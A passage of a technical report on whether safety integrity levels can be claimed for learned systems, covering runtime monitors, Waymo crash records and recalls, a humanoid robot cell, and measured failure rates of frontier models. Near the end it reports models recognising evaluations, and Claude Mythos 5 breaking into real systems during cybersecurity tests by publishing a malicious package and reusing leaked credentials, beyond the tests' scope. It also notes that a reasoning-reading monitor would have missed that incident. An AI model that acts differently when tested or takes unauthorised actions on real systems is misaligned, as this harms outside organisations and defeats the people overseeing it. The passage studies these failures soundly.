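A monitor can also look for signs that a network is likely to be wrong, without solving the task itself. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three such monitors for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle lie within the operational design domain. The second rejects pictures with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges. The third looks for unusual signals inside the network.

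The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that did not appear in the training data. The network was wrong on 20 per cent of them by a strict measure of position.

| Monitor | Share of the network's errors caught | Share of all pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23% | 21% |
| Picture properties | 20% | 19% |
| Signals inside the network | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 41% |

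The three monitors together were only slightly better than chance, since a monitor that rejected 41 per cent of pictures at random would catch about 41 per cent of the errors. The network was still wrong on about 18 per cent of the pictures they accepted. They also rejected 31 per cent of the whole set even though the network was right on those pictures. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors are not yet ready for safety-critical use, because they make the system unavailable too often.

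The researchers then tested the monitor of picture properties and the monitor of the network's internal signals on pictures with blur, fog, noise or excessive brightness. Even light noise made the monitor of picture properties reject almost every picture, so it caught every error. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16 per cent of the errors. The monitor of internal signals was the most selective on ordinary pictures, but it caught only 6 per cent of the errors under heavy noise.

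Developers can instead train a monitor on examples of the network's failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one for a network that detects people. Their monitor compares the network's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose image model and rejects pictures in which the network has probably missed somebody. They set its threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on ordinary photographs and kept it unchanged for six unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as sketches, cartoons and scenes in bad weather.

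| People found in the accepted pictures | Ordinary photographs | Unfamiliar kinds, average |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs | 65.1–65.5% | 29.8–32.8% |
| Monitor trained on failures | 84.5% | 34.2% |

The standard detectors hardly helped on ordinary photographs, because the network often misses people in pictures that look normal. The trained monitor helped much more, but most of its advantage disappeared on unfamiliar pictures. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85 per cent for both, which its results contradict. In bad weather, the most relevant case for a car, the share of people found rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent.

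Monitors for robots show a similar pattern. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five detectors of unfamiliar inputs on a learned robot controller that completed only 40 per cent of its tasks. The detectors' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising failures and successes, ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### The integrity of the monitor, the network and the pair

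A conventional monitor can achieve a SIL or an ASIL in the usual way. The claim has to include the monitor's sensor and the mechanism that brings about the safe state, because the protection fails if either does. The network gets no integrity level. Together, the network and monitor have the monitor's level, but only for hazards the monitor can detect. A laser scanner at SIL 2 can protect a worker from a moving robot arm, but it doesn't help if the learned controller picks up the wrong chemical.

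The network still affects which level the monitor needs, because the learned controller's dangerous proposals create the demands on the monitor, as the outlet valve's mistakes did for the tank's shutdown. At the tank's rates of one demand in ten years and 0.0005 tolerable accidents a year, the monitor would also need SIL 2. If there is a dangerous proposal every week, the monitor is in frequent use and its limit is

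0.0005 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour,

which is SIL 3. A developer who cannot show how rarely the controller makes dangerous proposals should therefore plan for the stricter case.

When the monitor is itself a network, neither part has a conventional basis for a SIL, and the main evidence is the pair's measured failure rate. If the first network misses one person in 100 and the monitor catches half of those misses, the pair misses one in 200. This calculation does not require the two networks to fail independently, provided that testers measured the monitor on the first network's own misses and under the conditions of use. Zimmermann and colleagues' pair still missed 15.5 per cent of the people in the ordinary photographs it accepted. Those photographs are harder than most views of a robot cell because they include many small and partly hidden figures, but a function that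 failed that often would not qualify even for SIL 1.

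## Evidence from road fleets and certified machines

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough to provide a measured accident rate for a system that relies on learned components. By the end of June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas.

### Three serious crashes in 271 million miles

On its public data page, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its own crash data come from the reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and official mileage, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets. It gives more weight to the human data from districts where its own cars drive most. Both counts include crashes that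 somebody else caused.

About 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the human rates for those may be too low.

Average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance. Waymo's published reduction of 95 per cent implies that its cars had three such crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated with the Poisson method Waymo uses for its own error bars, is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Even the upper end is about 15 per cent of the human figure. Waymo has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it does not publish one.

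To set this record beside the SIL bands, the miles have to become hours. Waymo gives no average speed. At an assumed 20 mph, the fleet drove for 13.6 million hours, and the rate of serious crashes was

3 ÷ 13.6 million ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

This is in the SIL 2 band, and would be at any average speed between about 9 and 90 mph. At 20 mph, the confidence interval is 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, which extends into the SIL 3 band. Other outcomes give quite different results.

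| Crashes with | Waymo, per hour at 20 mph | Band | Human drivers, per hour at 20 mph | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | none |
| Any reported injury | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | none | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | none |

None of these figures is a PFH, which counts the dangerous failures of a particular safety function. A crash rate includes crashes where another driver runs into a Waymo car waiting at a red light, but leaves out cases where a Waymo car drives through a closed lane without hitting anybody.

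The rate also applies to the whole taxi service, which includes several kinds of sensor, ordinary software, brakes, staff who advise the cars remotely, and managers who decide where the cars may drive. A network that often missed pedestrians could still be part of a service with few crashes if another sensor usually found them, so nobody can infer the error rate of one network from three serious crashes.

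### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

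The reduction in Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, close to Waymo's figure of 82 per cent. The reasonable-person test probably biases the comparison against Waymo, because many human drivers do not report crashes that they should.

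IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because operators have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. IIHS considers the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines what kinds of crashes driverless cars have, which avoids the need for mileage data. It compares the crashes that all operators reported for 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang used a language model to sort the operators' written accounts into crash types, and accepted a difference only if it held under several definitions of a reportable crash.

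Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, and 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for crashes involving a single vehicle. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into them, whereas human drivers do each equally often. Waymo's counts of injury crashes fit this pattern.

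| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A better network in the Waymo car could prevent only some of these, since the other driver is usually the one who fails to stop.

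Jang also found a bias in the injury figures. About half of the driverless crashes involved empty cars, which have no passengers to injure. Among crashes above the severity threshold, 28 per cent of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44 per cent. By this estimate, empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity.

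Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82 per cent, the same as its injury crashes. This is a good answer for injuries in general, but it is less conclusive for serious injuries, where the comparison is based on three crashes.

The written accounts are a weaker source than the counts because the operators write them. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had run into something in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only seven of these from the written accounts. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the recorded points of contact.

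### Cars that drove on past stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus shows flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August 2025 and covers 3,067 vehicles.

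The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove past it. No hardware had broken, and every car with that release had the same weakness. Under ISO 21448, this was a functional insufficiency, and the stopped bus was part of the triggering condition.

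Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. When NHTSA opened its investigation that October, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Over seven weeks this comes to 14 million miles, or 700,000 hours at 20 mph. If each cited event counts as a dangerous failure, the rate is

12 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

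which is too high even for SIL 1. The true rate may have been higher, because police do not see every event. None of the 12 events affected the crash statistics. As with missed pedestrians, the share of encounters in which the car drove on would be more informative than an hourly rate, but the filing does not say how many stopped buses the cars met.

Waymo installed corrected software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, another of its cars passed a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove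 on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

The network may have worked adequately, because the car stopped and asked for help. The failure came from the combination of software and person, so a SIL claim for the network alone would not have covered it.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the corrected software had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a register compiled from press reports, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025. The behaviour therefore continued after the correction, but it may have become less frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the later period lasted almost a year. If there had been 12 incidents in the first seven weeks and 20 in the next 50, for example, most would have come after the correction even though the weekly rate had fallen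 by about three quarters.

### Seven cars in one construction zone area

Another recall, covering 3,871 Waymo vehicles, concerned freeway construction zones. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

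Twelve of these 13 events happened on two days. If seven valves from one supplier failed on the same day, an engineer would look for a common cause before calculating a failure rate. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same road works, so the 13 events may amount to only two or three independent ones.

Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

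*Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the other November recall concerns manual traffic control, such as hand signals from police officers. In May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) had described cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

Keeping the cars off freeways narrows the operational design domain, which is a legitimate way to remove a hazard under ISO 21448. But no one could have foreseen the hazard of closed lanes from the low rate of serious crashes. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because the cars have too few freeway miles for a separate analysis.

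### How far the miles carry over to new software

The 271.3 million miles combine all of Waymo's software releases. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics. It also points out that researchers routinely combine different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Because the fleet has grown quickly, recent miles make up most of the total.

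Combining releases is reasonable for finding out whether the service has reduced crashes so far. It gives less support to a claim about the next release. The release with the school-bus problem was in wide use from mid-September 2025 until the correction began on 5 November, and covered roughly 14 million miles. Even if it had no serious crash, the zero-failure rule would show only that its rate was below

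3 ÷ 14 million miles ≈ 0.21 per million miles,

which is the human rate. In hours, the limit is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, in the SIL 1 band. To reach the 3 million failure-free hours needed for SIL 2, one unchanged release would have had to run for about 30 weeks at that fleet's pace.

Miles driven on earlier software are evidence that a new release is safe only if the change made nothing worse, and the school-bus case illustrates how hard that is to show. An existing feature that made cars clear the way for buses caused this problem only after engineers changed the predictions it depended on. An assessor who looked only at the functions engineers intended to change might have had no reason to test how the cars behaved around stopped school buses.

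Waymo uses a safety case and tests of each candidate release to decide whether the release is safe enough, and uses crash statistics only afterwards, to check that process. This approach is consistent with ISO 21448. The fleet record is strong evidence that the process has so far produced a service with fewer injuries than human driving, but it does not provide the rate of dangerous failures needed to support a SIL claim for any release, or any network within it.

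### Certified parts around a walking robot

Factories offer a different kind of evidence, because machine builders can buy sensors, switches and safety computers with certified integrity levels. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined how far such parts can help a two-legged robot meet certified safety requirements. The researchers work for Siemens, which makes the safety computer they used.

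The robot, a Unitree G1, carried small cubes between two stations in a space of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. If a person broke its beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety computer sent a stop command to the robot by radio.

For most machines, the remaining step is to cut the power with two heavy switches, called contactors, which brings the machine to rest. A walking robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person it is supposed to protect. Its safe state is standing still and balanced, which requires its control software to keep working. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because standard machinery safety rests on the assumption that a machine without power is safe.

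They compare their cell with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop to show where the gap is. The middle column gives dangerous failures per hour, calculated under IEC 62061, the machinery standard derived from IEC 61508.

| Step | Reference emergency stop | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the danger | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Certified light curtain and emergency stop, rate still to be calculated |
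| Decide to stop | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Certified safety computer, rate still to be calculated |
| Bring about the safe state | 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ (two contactors) | Radio link, robot's own computer and balancing software, no established rate |
| Total | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, SIL 3 | No SIL claimed |

The figures in the middle column come from the reference design and do not describe the robot. Even for the first two steps, engineers would have to repeat the calculation with data for the devices in the cell. The last step is a larger problem because the robot's onboard computer is ordinary commercial hardware, its balancing software is proprietary, and no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids covers how to assess them.

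A certificate for the light curtain therefore covers detection of a person at the boundary, and a certificate for the safety computer covers the decision to stop, but neither covers whether the robot stays upright. The researchers also fitted a laser-based obstacle stop to the robot, but left it out of the safety argument because they had not established its integrity or independence.

Ding and colleagues did measure how long the robot takes to stop. The light curtain needs 11 milliseconds, the safety computer up to 40, and the robot's own movement between 0.3 and 1 second, depending partly on whether one foot is in the air. They put the worst total at about 1.1 seconds. Safety engineers assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so the curtain would have to stand at least

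1.6 × 1.1 ≈ 1.8 metres

from the nearest point the robot can reach, plus an allowance for how far somebody can reach through the beams before the curtain reacts. Since the robot can also walk towards the person, the real distance may have to be greater.

The total of 1.1 seconds may be too low. It includes the usual radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds, but the delay can reach 192 milliseconds before the system treats the connection as lost. With the longer delay, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds, and the distance grows to about 2 metres.

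The researchers also interrupted the radio connection in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced stop within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. By the zero-failure rule, 12 successes give 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of falling is below about 22 per cent, which is not enough even for SIL 1.

A learned monitor could predict whether the robot can still stop safely and intervene while it can. Ding and colleagues expect that such a monitor could reduce the risk, but they do not expect it to provide a certifiable failure rate. Engineers usually avoid a SIL claim for a network by having a conventional device overrule it, but that fails here because no conventional device can hold the robot upright.

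### Outside assessment under the EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, requires manufacturers to involve an independent assessor, known as a notified body, in approving safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". As adopted in 2023, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

This rule clearly covers a component that keeps learning in use. The wording is less clear for a network with frozen parameters, whose behaviour evolved only during training. A manufacturer could argue that such a network is ordinary software, and an assessor could reply that its behaviour still came from data and that each retraining changes it. The rule determines who must examine the component, but it sets no error rate or number of trials. For a frozen person detector, the manufacturer and the notified body would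 still have to agree on how many staged entries are enough and how closely they must match conditions in the customer's plant.

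## What measured error rates of frontier models show

A notified body that examines a person detector knows what the detector is for. A frontier model answers questions, writes programs and carries out long tasks, and nobody has fully specified what it should do. Researchers can still measure how often it goes wrong, but that rate can support a SIL only if the function is defined, dangerous failure has an agreed meaning, demands can be counted, and the input distribution is stable.

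### What there is to count

A model as a whole has no safety function, but engineers can define one for it, such as refusing to explain how to make a toxic gas. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested requests for ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. In principle, a risk analysis could set a target for each refusal, but the analyst would have to estimate how often a harmful answer leads to an injury, with far less evidence than for the tank's outlet valve.

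A dangerous failure is harder to define. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability that a model produces one particular sentence of instructions. They could compute this exactly, but it excludes the same instructions worded differently. Many researchers instead have a second language model grade the answers. The measured rate then includes the grader's mistakes, and the two models may make some of the same errors.

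A model's failure rate depends on what counts as a demand. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a request for dangerous instructions, and the model complies with one such request in 100. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.01, but its failure rate over all conversations is one in a million. Published studies report both kinds of rate.

Developers of frontier models can estimate the input distribution more easily than the maker of a person detector can, because they have records of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They cut old conversations off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and graded that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

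However, the distribution was not stable. The typical variation in misbehaviour rates within one release was larger than the typical change between releases. Part of this may come from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as changes to the model's standing instructions, so the component was not entirely fixed either.

### An error rate in the SIL 1 band

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants.

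*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found a similar gap on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by rewording each question several ways.

| Test | Requirement | Share wrong | Band, if this were a PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam, five best models | Right on a single try | 2–4% | SIL 1 |
| Humanity's First Exam, five best models | Right on all repeats and variants | 14.2% on average | none |
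| GSM8K, median of 21 models | Right on the original wording | 6.2% | SIL 1 |
| GSM8K, median of 21 models | Right on every wording | 22.2% | none |

An error rate of 2 to 4 per cent falls within the SIL 1 band for PFD (0.01 to 0.1), but it does not establish a SIL, because miscounting mugs is not a dangerous failure of a safety function and no hazard analysis has set a target for it. A SIL also requires evidence of disciplined development, which a test score does not provide.

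Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the questions are also not a representative sample of use. This selection probably makes the error rate higher than it would be on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so the rate would also differ in a text-only application.

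The PFD column doesn't apply to most uses of a model, because it covers functions needed less than once a year. If a model makes one safety decision an hour and gets 3 per cent of them dangerously wrong, it averages 0.03 dangerous failures per hour, which is 3,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

### A thousand failures a day

Suppose instead that a model fails dangerously only once in a million queries, and that people send it a billion queries a day. The expected number of failures is

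10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000 a day,

or about 42 an hour. As a PFD, one in a million would be ten times lower than the bottom of the SIL 4 band. For one person who sends 100 queries a day, it amounts to about 4 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. An analyst therefore has to decide whether the target applies to one user or to the whole service. The whole service is the better choice for harms that reach other people, because an attack planned with a model's help can injure somebody who has never used it.

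By the zero-failure rule, rejecting a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million queries without a failure. The service receives that many in a little over four minutes, but somebody has to grade every answer, and the evidence is available only after release. Showing that the whole service meets a limit of one failure a year would take about three years of traffic without a failure.

### Forecasts from the most failure-prone queries

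Jones and colleagues tried to predict such failures from much smaller tests. Their method uses the fact that a model's answers vary. A query that the model refuses 999 times may still get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. They call the chance of a harmful answer to a given query its elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

If one query in n has a score above ψ, then for the highest scores the relationship should be close to a straight line,

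ln(1 ÷ n) = aψ + b.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect this. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

If p is written as a power of ten, the straight line means that the exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In an invented example, the exponent falls from 4 to 3 in the test, so the factor is three quarters.

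| Queries at least this failure-prone | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴ = 0.0001 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ = 0.001 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻²·²⁵ ≈ 0.006 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹ ≈ 0.02 | forecast |

A developer who had tested 1,000 queries and seen no harmful answer could thus expect a much worse query among the next 100,000. The chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n queries gets one answer is

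1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which can be high even if every single p is small.

The researchers tested Anthropic models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst single query among as many as 90,000, and the combined risk across as many as 500,000. For the worst query, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than the width of a SIL band. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk.

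These figures are for the probability of one particular sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word, and the average error was a factor of about 1.5. None of the tests extrapolated over more than three orders of magnitude, whereas a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

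### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, took on a more exactly defined problem. Given a distribution of inputs D, a model M and a property C that an output either has or lacks, estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small for ordinary sampling. It has the same form as Pai's failure probability for a learned model.

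One of their approaches is importance sampling. Suppose that one input in a million triggers the unwanted output. Researchers draw inputs from a different distribution, in which these inputs are 10,000 times as common, and count each hit as 1/10,000 of a hit. A thousand draws then produce about ten hits, and the estimate is

10 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁶.

Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the output, whereas the other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need such inputs. One version splits the model's internal signals for each sample into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may be false.

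Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on very small language models with one, two and four layers. The unwanted output was a single token (a word or piece of a word) with a true probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. The experiment used strings of independently chosen tokens as inputs and tested for a single output token, whereas the harmful behaviours that matter in frontier models take many words or actions.

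Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected for this with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. Parulekar and Liu's method reaches a rare event through a series of more likely steps. For example, six steps with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻⁶. This method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they should for a safety claim, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

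Importance sampling has since worked on larger models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. They could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ for a given query with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per query is still 100 times as likely as the one-in-a-million failure.

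*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts make models, including two frontier models, consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) extends such estimates to models that act as agents. All these methods can produce a low estimated rate for a stated distribution of inputs, but the developer still has to show that the distribution matches real use.

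### Users who search for failures

Some users choose their queries to produce failures, like an intruder who crawls into a robot cell. The simplest way is to repeat a query. If it gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one.

Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, 10,000 times each. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it produced 10,000 varied answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Rewording a request, without trying to deceive the model, could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

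The increase may be partly an artefact, because a language model graded the answers. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of the requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if the model had given none. The differences between models suggest that grading errors do not explain the whole increase, since the most resistant model had a flagged answer for only 17.9 per cent of requests. But to measure such low rates, the grader must make mistakes less often than the model gives harmful answers.

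### Tests that models can recognise

A test measures a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Williams and colleagues gave complete records of test runs and real conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked which were tests. The copies identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of runs from conventional tests, and wrongly classed 5.38 per cent of real conversations as tests. Most of these judgements came from obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

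A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so Williams and colleagues also looked for written reasoning in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated. Such reasoning appeared in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs in two groups of alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming or cheating, but in 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Graders also judged it to have affected the model's actions more often in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations. A low failure rate in an alignment test may therefore underestimate the failure rate in real use.

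Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem. On all three of the study's measures of test awareness, the rates in replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. OpenAI also used the replays to forecast misbehaviour rates before release, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates measured afterwards.

The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. If this were a dangerous failure on demand, the forecast would lie in the SIL 4 band and the result in the SIL 3 band. Most of the error seems to come from differences between the replay software and the real service, which engineers can reduce. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming each rate would stay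 the same as in the previous release, but they were more useful for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

Replaying a sample of conversations will probably miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one.

### Cybersecurity tests on the real internet

Confusion between tests and reality has also led models to attack real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth incident. The test instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's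 live database.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had called their surroundings a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment in September 2026. Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions one at a time to separate copies of the model, which classed 79 per cent of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in about 1 per cent of its actions.

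The researchers then replayed the moment before the model settled on its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it took harmful steps about as often as before. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when a message stated outright that the host was live, not a replica. A mistaken belief that it was in a test therefore does not fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

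The incidents also show that a rate can mislead without a count of demands. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no further cases as severe as the four incidents, which involved seven test runs. Most of the records gave the model no comparable opportunity, so seven runs in 481 million records, or about one in 70 million, is not a failure rate per demand. When Anthropic built a similar test with a misconfigured task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs.

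The 80 per cent cannot be used as a PFD for real conditions either, because the new test was a simulation and Anthropic is cautious about how far such results carry over. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are active. Anthropic saw no sign of misalignment this severe in its testing before release, because the tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

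Detection was also unreliable. Anthropic's first search missed some runs that had internet access. One new type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. A failure count that relies on such a monitor would be too low for cases in which the model's reasoning is wrong.

### Long runs and new versions

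The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5's run contained 1,881 actions. If each action had an independent failure probability of 0.001, a run of that length would have an 85 per cent chance of containing at least one failure. This calculation does not apply if one bad decision leads to the next.

Anthropic measured this dependence by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then letting Mythos 5 continue from a point near a harmful action.

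| Model's turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
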